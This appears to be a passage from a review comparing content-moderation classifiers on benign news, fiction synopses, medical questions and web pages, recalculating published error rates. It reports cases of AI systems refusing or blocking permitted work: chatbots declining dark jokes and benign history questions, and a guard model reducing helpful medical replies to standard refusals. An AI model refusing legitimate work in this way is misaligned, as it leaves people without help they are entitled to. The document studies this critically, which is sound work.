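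Changing the policy may not change a model's verdict as much as it should. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four general-purpose models on the same texts under three separate criteria: offensive wording, the author's harmful intent, and practical detail that would help someone cause harm. The intent criterion explicitly excluded reporting and quotation. The models often gave the same verdict under the intent and practical-detail criteria even when the correct verdicts differed.

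Zhang and colleagues did not test guard models or a set of news articles. They derived their correct answers from scores assigned by another language model, GPT-4.1, though human annotators largely agreed with those answers on a sample. The results are a good reason to check whether Llama Guard applies Meta's policy to news, rather than assume from the policy's wording that it does.

### Later comparisons

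*Guardians of digital safety* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extended the research to Anthropic's Claude and Google's smaller Gemma models, again using news articles among other texts. Its dedicated moderation systems were still OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard 3, so it doesn't test newer guards such as Llama Guard 4.

An audit of encyclopedia text suggests that serious subjects alone don't produce flag rates as high as those for news. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected Wikipedia text on 421 issues, including gun policy and religion, then submitted it to OpenAI's endpoint and asked several chatbots to repeat it. The share flagged or refused ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across the systems. One possible reason for the lower rates is that an encyclopedia article about gun policy may not describe a shooting,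 though the comparison with news is loose.

Brand safety services allow a more direct comparison on news. Companies often don't want their adverts next to stories about murder or war, so they pay these services to rate web pages. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and Oracle. The ratings were extracted from advertising data embedded in news pages and covered 3,219 articles from 51 websites. Because these services rate articles largely by subject, their triggers are closer to OpenAI's depiction trigger than to Llama Guard's facilitation trigger.

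IAS rated 54% of its articles unsafe, DoubleVerify about 35% and Oracle 22%. Part of the difference probably comes from the number of categories, since IAS has 29, DoubleVerify 17 and Oracle 10. The websites in each service's sample also differed. The next table therefore covers only articles that more than one service rated.

| Services | Articles | Disagreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
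| Oracle and IAS | 329 | 29.79% | 0.42 |
| Oracle and DoubleVerify | 249 | 14.06% | 0.53 |
| IAS and DoubleVerify | 94 | 37.23% | 0.19 |
| All three | 89 | 41.57% | 0.35 |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, subtracts agreement due to chance, but it calculates chance from the average flag rate, so it also penalises classifiers for flagging at different rates. Smith and colleagues treat 0.8 as the recommended minimum for reliable ratings and 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value for tentative conclusions. No pair reached 0.67. All 94 articles that both IAS and DoubleVerify rated came from Forbes, so the 0.19 may reflect that website as much as the services.

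Alpha can also be calculated for OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard on Newsweek, and it is at most about −0.02. Their average flag rate is 10.92%, which gives a chance agreement of 80.5%, and their actual agreement was at most 80.24%. All three pairs of advertising services had higher alphas, although on different articles.

The advertising services still disagreed a lot when Smith and colleagues compared only categories with closely matching names. Among articles that at least one of the two services had flagged for the category, IAS and DoubleVerify disagreed on 19 of 26 for violence, Oracle and IAS on 37 of 61 for crime, and Oracle and DoubleVerify on 24 of 42 for death and injury. The samples are small, and the services may define the categories differently. OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard disagreed about violence on more than 99% of the Newsweek articles that at least one of them had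 flagged for it.

Some of the ratings look like plain mistakes. IAS rated an article about an update to Samsung Galaxy phones as high risk for drugs. DoubleVerify didn't flag a report on the Hezbollah pager explosions for death and injury, although the report gave a toll of 9 dead and 2,750 injured. IAS has separate categories for adult and sexual content, and its ratings in the two contradicted each other on 155 of the 179 articles it flagged under at least one of them. Twelve of the more serious contradictions involved articles about sexual assault, sex trafficking or rape.

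If Llama Guard flagged text for depicting harm, it would probably flag many more crime stories, but these results suggest it would still disagree with OpenAI's endpoint on some news reports. Classifiers that all respond to a story's subject can still disagree about whether the story contains violence.

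## Fiction, film and television plots

OpenAI's definition of violence doesn't distinguish between real and fictional violence, so its moderation endpoint should flag a crime drama as easily as a crime report. *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford et al., 2024) measured how much popular television the endpoint would flag. The sample was all 1,392 first-season episodes of 100 widely watched shows, including *Game of Thrones* and *The Big Bang Theory*.

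The researchers gathered 3,309 synopses, up to three per episode: a one-sentence summary from IMDb, a longer one from Wikipedia and, for 528 episodes, a detailed account by IMDb users. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from the synopses, and they also found 81 real scripts, one per show. They then ran all the synopses and scripts through the endpoint.

| Scripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
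| Real scripts, all | 69.1% |
| Real scripts rated TV-PG (unsuitable for younger children) | 50% |
| Real scripts rated TV-14 (unsuitable for under-14s) | 71% |
| Scripts by GPT-3.5 | 18.6% |
| Scripts by GPT-4 | 17.2% |

Length probably explains part of the gap between real and generated scripts. The real ones averaged 11,728 words, while the generated ones averaged under 600 in a pilot test. The generated scripts may also have been tamer than the episodes. The endpoint flagged the most detailed synopses more often than the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them, and Mahomed and colleagues suspect GPT-4 left material out.

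Violence scored far higher than any other category. The five shows with the largest share of flagged GPT-3.5 scripts were *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*, and all but *Game of Thrones* are superhero shows full of fights. OpenAI was already using its current definition of violence, so most of the violence flags were probably correct under its policy, even for shows that many families watch together.

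Crime shows were about 17 percentage points more likely to have a flagged GPT-3.5 script than other shows with the same age rating and the same other genres. Mysteries were about 8 points less likely. A mystery can start after the murder and focus on the suspects, which might explain the difference, but the researchers didn't test this.

The results for suicide fit OpenAI's definitions less well. Detailed synopses of episodes that IMDb users had tagged with suicide scored very high for violence but well below the flagging threshold for self-harm, although OpenAI's self-harm category covers depictions of suicide. This is only weak evidence that the classifier was narrower than its definition, because few episodes had these tags and the tags included "suicide bomber" and "murder disguised as suicide".

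The figures from Mahomed and colleagues don't quite establish their conclusion that ChatGPT would block much of mainstream television. In late 2023, ChatGPT either highlighted flagged text in orange and left it readable, or hid it behind a red notice. The endpoint's output doesn't indicate which it would do.

### Repeated runs

The endpoint didn't always return the same scores for the same text. To measure the variation, the researchers submitted one generated script, based on the first episode of *Game of Thrones*, 100 times. The running averages began to settle after about 20 runs, and the researchers judged 40 to 60 runs enough for stable results. They ran each generated script 20 times and each real script 60 times.

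This variation matters most near a threshold. The researchers estimated that the endpoint flagged violence at scores above about 0.62, so a script that scored 0.61 on one run and 0.63 on the next would be flagged only the second time. In any comparison based on single runs, some of the disagreement between two classifiers could therefore come from one classifier's scores varying between runs. The researchers report how the scores settled but not how often a verdict changed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

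The researchers do report that 88.3% of verdicts matched in another test, but that test compared two different scripts GPT-3.5 wrote from the same synopsis, so it measures variation in the writing as well as in the moderation. In that test, they counted a script as flagged if any of its 20 runs was flagged. If they used the same rule for the main results, the real scripts had three times as many chances to be flagged as the generated ones.

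### Five systems on plot summaries

Finding out whether classifiers disagree requires testing more than one. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) tested five systems: Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard, Google's text moderation service, and Claude (Anthropic's general-purpose model) with a moderation prompt that Anthropic had published. Three of the researchers had also worked on the television audit.

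The researchers started with the top 10,000 films and shows on The Movie Database and kept only English-language US releases. They collected film plots from Wikipedia and synopses of first-season television episodes from several sites. In an earlier version of the study, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues, 2024), film plots averaged 612 words, short television synopses 44 and long ones 867.

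The researchers used age ratings as reference labels. In their main analysis, they counted a synopsis as benign if the film was rated PG-13 or lower, or the episode TV-14 or lower. A stricter version lowered the limits to PG and TV-PG.

The researchers combined the plots with the 1,680 test texts that OpenAI released in 2022 and called the result their generative-AI collection. The name refers to the kind of writing people might ask a chatbot for, but the plot summaries came from websites. On the benign texts in this collection, the false-positive rate was about 3% for OpenAI's endpoint, 6% for Llama Guard and 8% for Claude. For Perspective and Google's service, the researchers used only scores, so those two have no comparable rates.

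These figures don't cover fiction alone, because OpenAI's test texts include messages about subjects such as self-harm and race, but the paper's appendix contains enough detail to estimate separate rates. For example, OpenAI's endpoint flagged 8 of the 68 benign film plots related to non-Christian religions (11.8%). This was 1.64 times its rate for all benign film plots, so the overall rate was about 7.2% (11.8 / 1.64). The same calculation gives the other figures in the table, which are approximate because the number of benign texts differs slightly between systems.

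| Benign texts | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film plots | 7% | 0.1% | 7% |
| Short television synopses | 0.3% | 8% | 5% |
| Long television synopses | 9% | 4% | 14% |
| OpenAI's test texts | 14% | 19% | 31% |

All three systems did worst on OpenAI's test texts. On film plots, OpenAI's endpoint flagged about 50 times as many benign texts as Llama Guard, but on short television synopses, Llama Guard flagged more than 20 times as many as OpenAI's endpoint. The two must have disagreed on at least 7% of the benign texts in each of these sets, while the combined rates of 3% and 6% imply a minimum of only about 3%.

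The film result is what one would expect from the policies, because plot summaries often depict violence but rarely help or encourage anyone to commit it. The policies don't explain the result for short television synopses, because a one-sentence plot has even less room to help anyone commit a crime. Length may matter, since the researchers found that Llama Guard made fewer false flags on longer texts. But the long television synopses were longer than the film plots, and Llama Guard still flagged 4% of them.

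The study mainly examines whether classifiers treat text about some identity groups worse than other text, which is hard to measure with film plots. The group for non-Christian religions includes films from Wikipedia's lists on Satanism and Voodoo as well as Islam, Judaism and Buddhism, so horror plots could account for some of the group's higher flag rate. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate identity from plot in these films, and they also test template sentences in which only the identity word changes.

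### What the flagged texts were about

To investigate the causes of the errors, the researchers read 50 benign texts from the generative-AI collection for each system. For OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard and Claude, they read texts that the system had wrongly flagged, according to the reference labels. For Perspective and Google's service, they sampled from the 1,500 benign texts with the highest scores. They labelled each text by hand with any of six categories that applied: politics, religion, identity bias, sexual content, hate and violence. The table shows the most informative counts.

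| System | Violence | Sexual content | Politics | No category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29 | 25 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard | 11 | 3 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude | 32 | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Google | 30 | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| Perspective | 24 | 11 | 3 | 19 |

With 50 texts per system, any of these shares could be off by up to about 14 percentage points. That margin is far too small to explain why 34 of Llama Guard's texts fitted no category, compared with one of OpenAI's.

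The researchers' categories describe what a text is about, not which rule led to the flag. One of OpenAI's examples is a synopsis in which investigators find that someone is liquefying people's brains. The flag is wrong judged by age rating but right under OpenAI's definition of violence, because the synopsis depicts death. Another example is about a girl who accuses her stepfather of rape. The researchers coded it as sexual content, but it falls outside OpenAI's definition of that category, as a report on a rape trial would. If OpenAI's endpoint flagged it under that category, the flag was a mistake.

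Claude's flags look worse when judged against its instructions. Those instructions, from Anthropic's prompt, were to block text "promoting violence", explicit sexual content and a few other things, and to allow most other text. One synopsis it blocked is about the murder of a call girl whose colleague is the only witness, but the synopsis doesn't promote violence and isn't sexually explicit. Claude and OpenAI's endpoint had similar numbers of violent texts in their samples, but many of Claude's flags were probably errors under its own policy, while many of OpenAI's were not.

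Some of Llama Guard's flags are even harder to explain. It flagged a synopsis in which two racing drivers must cooperate to win a tournament, and another in which a zoologist has a nanny arrested for taking three ducklings from a park. Proebsting and colleagues call many of the flagged texts largely benign.

Llama Guard most likely flagged both the duckling and racing synopses in error. The absence of a hand-coded category doesn't prove this, because Llama Guard's policy also covered crime, weapons, drugs and self-harm, and the hand coding had no categories for those. The duckling plot involves an alleged crime, but the prompt prohibited helping people plan crimes or encouraging them, and the synopsis does neither. The prompt also explicitly allowed discussion of violence. The racing synopsis has no apparent connection to the policy.

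The prompt listed the six categories of the first Llama Guard, so newer versions may not make the same mistakes. The researchers also used an older OpenAI model. They estimated thresholds for 11 categories, while the current model has 13.

The hand coding would have been more useful if it had also covered a sample of texts that Llama Guard correctly passed. If about a fifth of those also contained violence, the 11 violent texts among Llama Guard's 50 false positives would be no more than expected by chance, and violence would have little to do with its flags. For OpenAI's endpoint, the same comparison would show how strongly violence raises the risk of a flag.

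The hand-coded samples, like the combined rates, also include some of OpenAI's test texts. Those texts make up about 7% of the collection, but because their false-positive rate is high, they account for at least a fifth of the false positives from OpenAI's endpoint. The published examples include a message from someone discussing how well their tattoos covered their scars. This isn't a plot summary, so some of the 29 violent texts may not come from film and television either.

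For Perspective, a text could be in the sample without having a high score in absolute terms. One example is a summary of an episode in which Peppa Pig and her brother dress up as their parents. A collection of mostly polite plot summaries may not contain 1,500 texts that anyone would call toxic, so some harmless ones were bound to score among the highest.

### Age ratings as reference labels

Using age ratings as labels saves researchers the cost of labelling thousands of texts, because people outside the AI companies have already judged the films and shows. The ratings also reflect widely accepted standards. AI companies generally require users to be at least 13, and Proebsting and colleagues add that a synopsis of a PG-13 film should be suitable for a 13-year-old because it leaves out much of what is in the film.

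That last argument is reasonable but not conclusive. When a film keeps a killing off screen, its synopsis still has to make clear who died, so the synopsis may be more explicit about the event than the film, even if it is much less upsetting.

A developer could also object that it never agreed to follow film ratings. A company that makes a story app for young children might want to block all depictions of murder, including those in PG-13 films. Proebsting and colleagues accept that companies can set their own standards and may have good reasons to be cautious, since chatbots have harmed real people. They argue that it is still worth measuring how far private filters depart from public norms.

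This seems right, but it means the false-positive rates measure how often flags conflict with age ratings, and only some of those conflicts are mistakes under the developer's policy. For example, a summary of a PG-13 war film can be suitable for teenagers and still meet OpenAI's definition of violence.

False-positive rates also depend heavily on which age ratings count as benign. When only films rated G or PG count, Claude's rate on film plots falls from about 7% to 0.5%, by the same calculation as before. Nearly all of its false flags on film plots were therefore for PG-13 films. The rate for OpenAI's endpoint on short television synopses falls from about 0.3% to 0.02%.

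Even the looser cut-off excludes films rated R and episodes rated TV-MA, the rating for mature audiences, though the researchers note that many of their synopses may be appropriate. Excluding them is sensible when the aim is to be confident that every remaining text is benign. But it also removes much of the darkest crime and horror, so the false-positive rate for crime fiction as a whole could be higher than the measured one.

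### From synopses to prose fiction

A synopsis is closer to a news report than to a novel, because it names the killer and the victim without describing the killing in detail. The murder scene in a crime novel describes the wound and the blood, and a novel can also have a narrator who enjoys the killing or a character who threatens someone at length. Neither team tested novels, short stories or fan fiction, so their rates can't be applied to those forms.

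Real scripts are a better guide than synopses because they contain dialogue and describe the action scene by scene. They had high scores for harassment and sexual content as well as violence. The 69% flag rate for scripts is far above the rates for synopses, but it came from different shows and, most likely, a different version of OpenAI's model. Mahomed and colleagues ran the scripts only through OpenAI's endpoint, and Proebsting and colleagues tested no scripts, so neither study shows how much classifiers disagree about them.

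Writers have described problems with original fiction and comedy, but their accounts are mainly about chatbots. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), comedians who had tried writing with language models complained that moderation kept them from their usual subjects. One said a model refused to write dark jokes because it seemed to treat the comedian as suicidal. A chatbot can refuse like this without a separate classifier flagging the request. In the television audit, GPT-4 similarly declined to write an episode of *Sex Education* because the material might be explicit, but then wrote a script anyway.

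## Medical and educational text

Medical writing often contains information that would help a criminal, which is rare in crime fiction. A pharmacology textbook has to state what dose of a painkiller damages the liver, and a poisoner could use the same figure. Facilitation triggers are therefore harder to apply to medicine than to news and fiction, most of which they should let through.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) tests four classifiers on medical questions. Its benchmark has 1,100 high-risk queries, 110 in each of ten categories such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. Language models drafted the queries, and reviewers with a medical background rewrote or removed the weak ones. About 40% of the queries have a professional framing, such as a claim that the answer is for a toxicology report. The comparison set is 1,000 benign questions from MedQA,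 a collection based on the US medical licensing exam.

The table shows how many questions each classifier blocked. Granite Guardian is a guard model from IBM.

| Classifier | Benign questions blocked | High-risk queries blocked | Recall as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 74 (7.4%) | 1,085 | 98.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53 (5.3%) | 1,044 | 98.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 38 (3.8%) | 1,063 | 97.5% |
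| OpenAI's endpoint | 2 (0.2%) | 506 | 46.0% |

Some of these figures conflict. A count of 1,044 out of 1,100 gives ShieldGemma a recall of 94.9%, and 1,063 gives Granite Guardian 96.6%. An appendix to the paper also lists lower false-positive rates than the main table: 6.4% for Llama Guard, 1.3% for ShieldGemma and 0.1% for OpenAI's endpoint. The three rank in the same order in both places, but ShieldGemma's rate is four times as high in the main table.

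Llama Guard 3 flagged 37 times as many of the benign medical questions as OpenAI's endpoint did. The news results were the reverse, with the endpoint flagging 20 times as many Newsweek articles as Llama Guard 3. However, the medical test used the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, while the news test used a larger one.

OpenAI's written policy doesn't fully explain the endpoint's low flagging rate. The policy's definition of violence covers text that depicts physical injury, and a medical licensing exam includes patients with stab wounds, burns and broken bones. Far more than two of the 1,000 questions probably describe an injury, so the endpoint seems to flag less clinical text than the definition covers.

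### Which questions the guards blocked

Li and colleagues print three of the benign questions that Llama Guard blocked. They read like brief requests from a professional, whereas a licensing exam question usually describes a patient in a short paragraph and asks for the diagnosis or the next step. One asks which drug combinations relieve breathing distress in dying patients, and another asks which substances cause a short loss of consciousness and how easily screening misses them. The researchers shortened the questions for printing, but that wouldn't change their style so much.

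Ordinary exam questions are probably an easy test for guard models. *Evaluating Bard Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Vision Against Student Performance* includes Google's safety ratings for 1,026 medical exam questions with images, each rated for four types of harm. Of the 4,104 ratings, 10 were "low" and the rest "negligible". If most of the benign questions in Li and colleagues' benchmark are similar, the guards would probably block a larger share of questions about toxicology or palliative care.

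Li and colleagues publish totals for the benign questions but no breakdown by policy category. Some of Llama Guard's blocks could come from its rule against specialised medical advice, which neither OpenAI nor Google has in its policy. Llama Guard can't be applying that rule consistently to requests, though, because nearly every exam question asks for a medical judgement and it blocked only 74. ShieldGemma blocked 53 without such a rule.

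The totals also don't show whether Llama Guard and ShieldGemma blocked the same questions. The two disagreed on only 21 questions if all 53 that ShieldGemma blocked were among Llama Guard's 74, and on 127 if none were. Kappa could therefore be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.82, from slightly worse than chance to strong agreement.

In the appendix, the block rates are 6.4% and 1.3%, so the guards blocked 64 and 13 questions and disagreed on between 51 and 77, which puts kappa at 0.32 at most. The two guards could be nearly interchangeable on benign medical questions under the main table's figures, but not under the appendix's. Li and colleagues plan to give qualified researchers access to the benchmark, which would let them compare the verdicts question by question.

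### Health questions written from Wikipedia

Choi and colleagues used benign questions closer to dangerous subjects. They collected technical terms in finance, health and law from Wikipedia, and had GPT-4o discard those unrelated to harmful situations. GPT-4o then wrote harmful and benign prompts about the remaining terms. The resulting test set has 964 items on finance, 771 on health and 540 on law.

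The table shows the share of benign prompts each guard model wrongly flagged and the share of harmful health prompts it caught. WildGuard is an open guard model, and ExpGuard is the researchers' own.

| Guard model | Benign finance flagged | Benign health flagged | Benign law flagged | Harmful health caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | 1.8% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 25.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 15.2% | 36.0% | 24.5% | 76.3% |
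| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.6% | 15.6% | 7.5% | 60.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 23.9% |
| WildGuard | 3.9% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 70.0% |
| ExpGuard | 2.3% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 85.8% |

ExpGuard has an advantage because Choi and colleagues trained it on prompts they produced in the same way as the test prompts. Comparing Llama Guard 3 with ShieldGemma is more informative. ShieldGemma flagged almost nothing, so the two must have disagreed on between 15.3% and 15.9% of the benign health prompts.

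ShieldGemma's results also differ greatly between the two studies. Its 9-billion-parameter version flagged 24% of Choi and colleagues' harmful health prompts, while the 2-billion-parameter version flagged at least 95% of Li and colleagues' high-risk queries. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in the harmful prompts. Li and colleagues concentrated on lethal or violent uses of medicine, whereas Choi and colleagues also included fraud and unqualified advice, which ShieldGemma's guidelines don't cover.

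#### The specialised-advice explanation

The first Llama Guard had no category for specialised advice and flagged none of the benign health prompts. Llama Guard 3 has that category and flagged 15.6% of them. It made more false flags in health than in any other field, about twice as many as in law and three times as many as in finance.

A lower threshold alone can't explain the change between versions. Choi and colleagues also set each model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the benign health prompts. At that setting, the first Llama Guard caught 69.5% of the harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 only 39.7%. Llama Guard 3 therefore scored some benign health prompts above most of the harmful ones, which is consistent with a model that classifies requests for medical advice as unsafe in themselves.

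Legal text shows a similar pattern. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of tests for guard models in several fields, includes a set of legal texts. The first Llama Guard and both tested versions of ShieldGemma had a false-positive rate of zero on these texts, but the rate was about 83% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 88% for Llama Guard 4. Legal advice also counts as specialised advice under Meta's policy. The rates for individual categories move in steps of 10 percentage points, however, so each category probably contains only about ten texts.

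This is good circumstantial evidence that the specialised-advice rule causes some of the flags, but it isn't conclusive, because Meta also built each version of Llama Guard on a different Llama model. Breaking the flags down by category would be a much better test. If most of Llama Guard 3's flags on benign health prompts were for specialised advice, many of the "errors" would be correct under Meta's policy.

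#### What counts as harmful in medicine

The reference labels are also less certain for health than for the other fields. Claude, Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen each assigned every generated prompt to a harm category or marked it as harmless. All three agreed on the exact category for 76% of finance prompts and 69% of law prompts, but only 50% of health prompts. Some of this disagreement was about the type of harm, not whether the prompt was harmful.

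Choi and colleagues kept a prompt if at least two models chose the same category and that category matched what they had asked GPT-4o to write. Team members with banking experience then checked the finance labels in the test set and agreed closely with the models, with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts. The researchers treat this agreement as support for the health and law labels too. That seems too generous for health, because the models disagreed most there and no clinician checked the labels.

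One published example is a question about how to perform Durkan's test, in which a clinician presses on a patient's wrist to check for carpal tunnel syndrome. A medical student could easily ask this question while revising for an exam. Two of the three models classified it as "Unqualified Professional Advice", and the third classified it as harmless.

Unqualified advice makes up 1,094 of the 4,022 harmful health items in the full dataset (27%), compared with about 1% in each of the other two fields. When OpenAI's endpoint does not flag such a prompt, it may be correctly applying OpenAI's own policy.

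Choi and colleagues give false-positive rates for guard models but not for moderation APIs. For the APIs they report F1, which was 1.0% on health prompts for both OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective. If c is the number of harmful prompts caught, m the number missed and w the number of benign prompts wrongly flagged, then

F1 = 2c / (2c + w + m).

The guards' error rates imply that about 390 of the health prompts were harmful and about 380 were benign. An API would have an F1 of 1.0% if it caught 2 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none, or if it caught 3 and wrongly flagged 200. The second case is unlikely for OpenAI's endpoint, which blocked few of Li and colleagues' benign questions, but F1 alone can't rule it out. The low F1 does show that both APIs missed nearly all of the harmful prompts.

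### From questions to documents

Guard models' results on exam questions don't necessarily apply to textbooks or patients' notes. A guard model has to judge a question by what a helpful answer would include, but these documents contain the information itself, such as a dose or a procedure.

Choi and colleagues also tested chatbot replies, which are a little closer to medical text. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 13.9% of the benign health replies and Llama Guard 2 flagged 39.6%, similar to their rates on prompts. ShieldGemma flagged none. But the replies are short, and some are refusals, which contain no medical explanation.

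In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a team used GPT-4 to summarise hospital stays from real patient records. The default moderation system blocked prompts whose language it classified as violent, so the team had to install a custom configuration.

*Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* reports that Microsoft's Azure content filter prevented GPT-4 from giving a usable answer for 3 of 200 emergency department notes, or 1.5%. The researchers were using the model to find out whether patients had been in prison. With so few notes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4%. The researchers omitted the three notes, which is reasonable for a small test but could bias a larger study if the omitted notes were the ones about assault or self-harm.

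Both cases concern the filters attached to a particular service, and neither compares classifiers on the same notes. But they show that moderation can block ordinary clinical records, which a hospital might overlook because of the low rates on exam questions.

### Safe, topical and toxic web pages

*Towards Safer Pretraining*, by Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft, sorts whole web pages into three classes. Safe pages are unrelated to the harms in question, topical pages discuss harm neutrally, and toxic pages promote harm or help someone commit it. The topical examples include an encyclopedia article on riots, clinical resources on sexual health and material on recovery from addiction. This class is close to benign text about harmful subjects, and separating it from the safe class lets researchers test directly whether a classifier mistakes discussion of harm for promotion of it.

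The researchers started with a million random web pages and used GPT-4o to find about 50,000 that might relate to any of five kinds of harm. From these they selected 491 pages, including some unrelated ones for variety. Two experts, each with more than five years' experience of judging such content, labelled the pages independently and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, just below the recommended 0.8.

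Perspective is designed for short comments, so the researchers split each page into 500-character chunks and used the highest chunk score as the page's score. With a threshold of 0.4, Perspective had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51 on the toxic class. The low recall isn't surprising, given that the scheme includes misinformation and illegal activities as well as abuse.

The precision doesn't reveal how often Perspective flagged topical pages. The number of wrong flags is

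wrong flags = correct flags × (1 − precision) / precision.

The published counts by type of harm add up to 167 toxic labels and 211 topical ones. If each page has only one label and the precision and recall apply to the full set, Perspective caught about 85 toxic pages (0.51 × 167) and wrongly flagged about 21 others. The published precision is compatible with a false-positive rate on topical pages anywhere from zero, if all 21 were safe pages, to about 10%, if all were topical.

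Perspective's precision also depends on the mix of pages. In C4, a large collection of web text used to train language models, the researchers estimate that 6.8% of pages are topical and 2.1% are toxic. That is more than three topical pages for every toxic one, while the expert-labelled set has only slightly more topical pages than toxic ones. If Perspective kept the same recall on C4 and wrongly flagged 10% of topical pages and no safe pages, its precision would be about 61%.

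#### Pages that report hateful acts

Mendu and colleagues also wrote a long prompt that tells GPT-4o how to separate discussion from promotion. With this prompt, GPT-4o did better than Perspective overall, reaching a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 on toxic pages. On hate and violence, precision fell to 0.73 and recall to 0.61. They attribute the drop to "reporting" pages, which describe a hateful statement or violent incident without justifying it.

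HarmFormer is a smaller classifier trained on about 253,000 pages that GPT-4o had labelled using the same prompt. Its precision on hate and violence was 0.59 and its recall was 0.44, and most of its false positives were reporting pages. The test labels also came from GPT-4o, so HarmFormer may have been right in some of the cases counted as mistakes.

Both classifiers had instructions or training aimed at this distinction but still handled it poorly. A classifier may therefore block a news report even when its rules exempt reporting. A local paper's account of racist abuse is the kind of page most likely to be misclassified, because it may have to repeat the abuse to explain what happened.

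### Suicide prevention, sex education and history

No published study appears to directly compare several classifiers on textbooks, sex education leaflets, suicide-prevention guides or history worksheets. Dai and colleagues' audit of Wikipedia text may be the closest large test on educational documents, but it covers social issues in general.

Mendu and colleagues' results on self-harm give a little evidence about prevention material. Their set contains 12 toxic pages on self-harm and 38 topical ones, a category that includes recovery programmes and clinical guidelines for eating disorders. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.83 on the toxic pages, or roughly 10 correct flags and 7 wrong ones. If all 7 wrong flags were on topical self-harm pages, GPT-4o flagged 18% of those pages. With only 12 toxic pages, a few different verdicts would change these figures considerably.

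Other evidence on self-harm comes from messages rather than documents. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) compares a filter from Verily, a health technology company, with moderation systems from OpenAI and NVIDIA on 1,800 messages. The aim is to notice when someone is in crisis, so a flag may be a reason to offer help rather than block the message.

OpenAI's model caught 70% of the messages in the self-harm class and flagged 17% of the others. NVIDIA's system caught 84% and flagged almost half of the others. The two therefore disagreed on at least 30% of the messages outside the self-harm class. Some of the flags on these messages may have been correct under OpenAI's policy, because the dataset has a separate class for suicide and OpenAI's self-harm category includes suicide. Verily's filter had far fewer false positives than either, but Verily also created the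 dataset.

These results don't show how the classifiers would treat the clinician's questions about suicide. A classifier that reacts to any mention of suicide would flag those questions, which only check for a crisis, as well as the patient's answers, which may show one.

Blocking a message about suicide can also remove useful help. Li and colleagues scored chatbot replies to their high-risk queries for safe helpfulness, which requires sound guidance without dangerous detail. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose chatbot model, scored 96.2% without a guard and 1.3% with Llama Guard 3 in front of it, because users then received only a standard refusal. Few of the chatbot's replies were unsafe even without the guard, which reduced their share from 1.6% to 0.1%.

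The evidence on sex education also comes mainly from chatbots. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* tested three chatbots on questions based on calls to a sexual health clinic. One chatbot, Azure, couldn't answer some of the questions because of its restricted configuration. When those questions were excluded, the gap between Azure and the best chatbot narrowed considerably. On the remaining 168 questions, Azure scored 79.2% for correctness and the best chatbot scored 83.9%. Much of Azure's apparent weakness therefore came from failing to answer rather than from giving wrong information. The result doesn't show whether a moderation API would flag a leaflet that answers the same questions.

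The closest evidence on history comes from *SSP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots refuse benign questions that are close to a forbidden subject. On average, the chatbots refused 13.3% of questions on sensitive historical and political topics, 16.3% on hate and discrimination, and 3.3% on illegal activities. Chatbots that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the benign ones.

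Those figures measure whether a chatbot answers a request, not how a classifier labels a finished text. A chatbot could refuse to explain a slur to a pupil but agree to grade a worksheet that quotes it. A moderation API could flag the worksheet because it contains the slur, but pass the pupil's question because the word doesn't appear in it.

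## Slurs and identity terms in text that is not hateful

A moderation API that flags a history worksheet for quoting a slur may be applying its policy, or it may have learned to treat the word itself as evidence of hate. When most of the labelled training texts that contain a word are hateful, a classifier makes fewer mistakes in training if it raises its score whenever that word appears. It may then also raise the score of a lesson or news report that contains the word.

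Ordinary names for groups can pick up the same association. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) examined HateXplain, a collection of short posts that human annotators labelled for hate speech. Of the sentences with neutral terms for minority groups, 85% were labelled hateful, as were 97% of those with terms associated with Muslims.

Suppose a training set is half hateful and half benign, and 97% of the texts containing "Muslim" are hateful. The word is then about 32 times as common in the hateful half (97 / 3). A classifier that only added up the evidence from each word would flag a sentence about a Muslim family's bakery unless the other words were equally strong evidence that it was benign. Modern classifiers also use context, but they need enough benign examples to learn from.

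With slurs, the classifier also has to tell use (applying the slur to someone) from mention (quoting or discussing it). The worksheet mentions a slur, and so does a lot of counterspeech, which often quotes the hateful remarks it challenges. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) treats failure to distinguish the two as a direct cause of wrongly flagged text.

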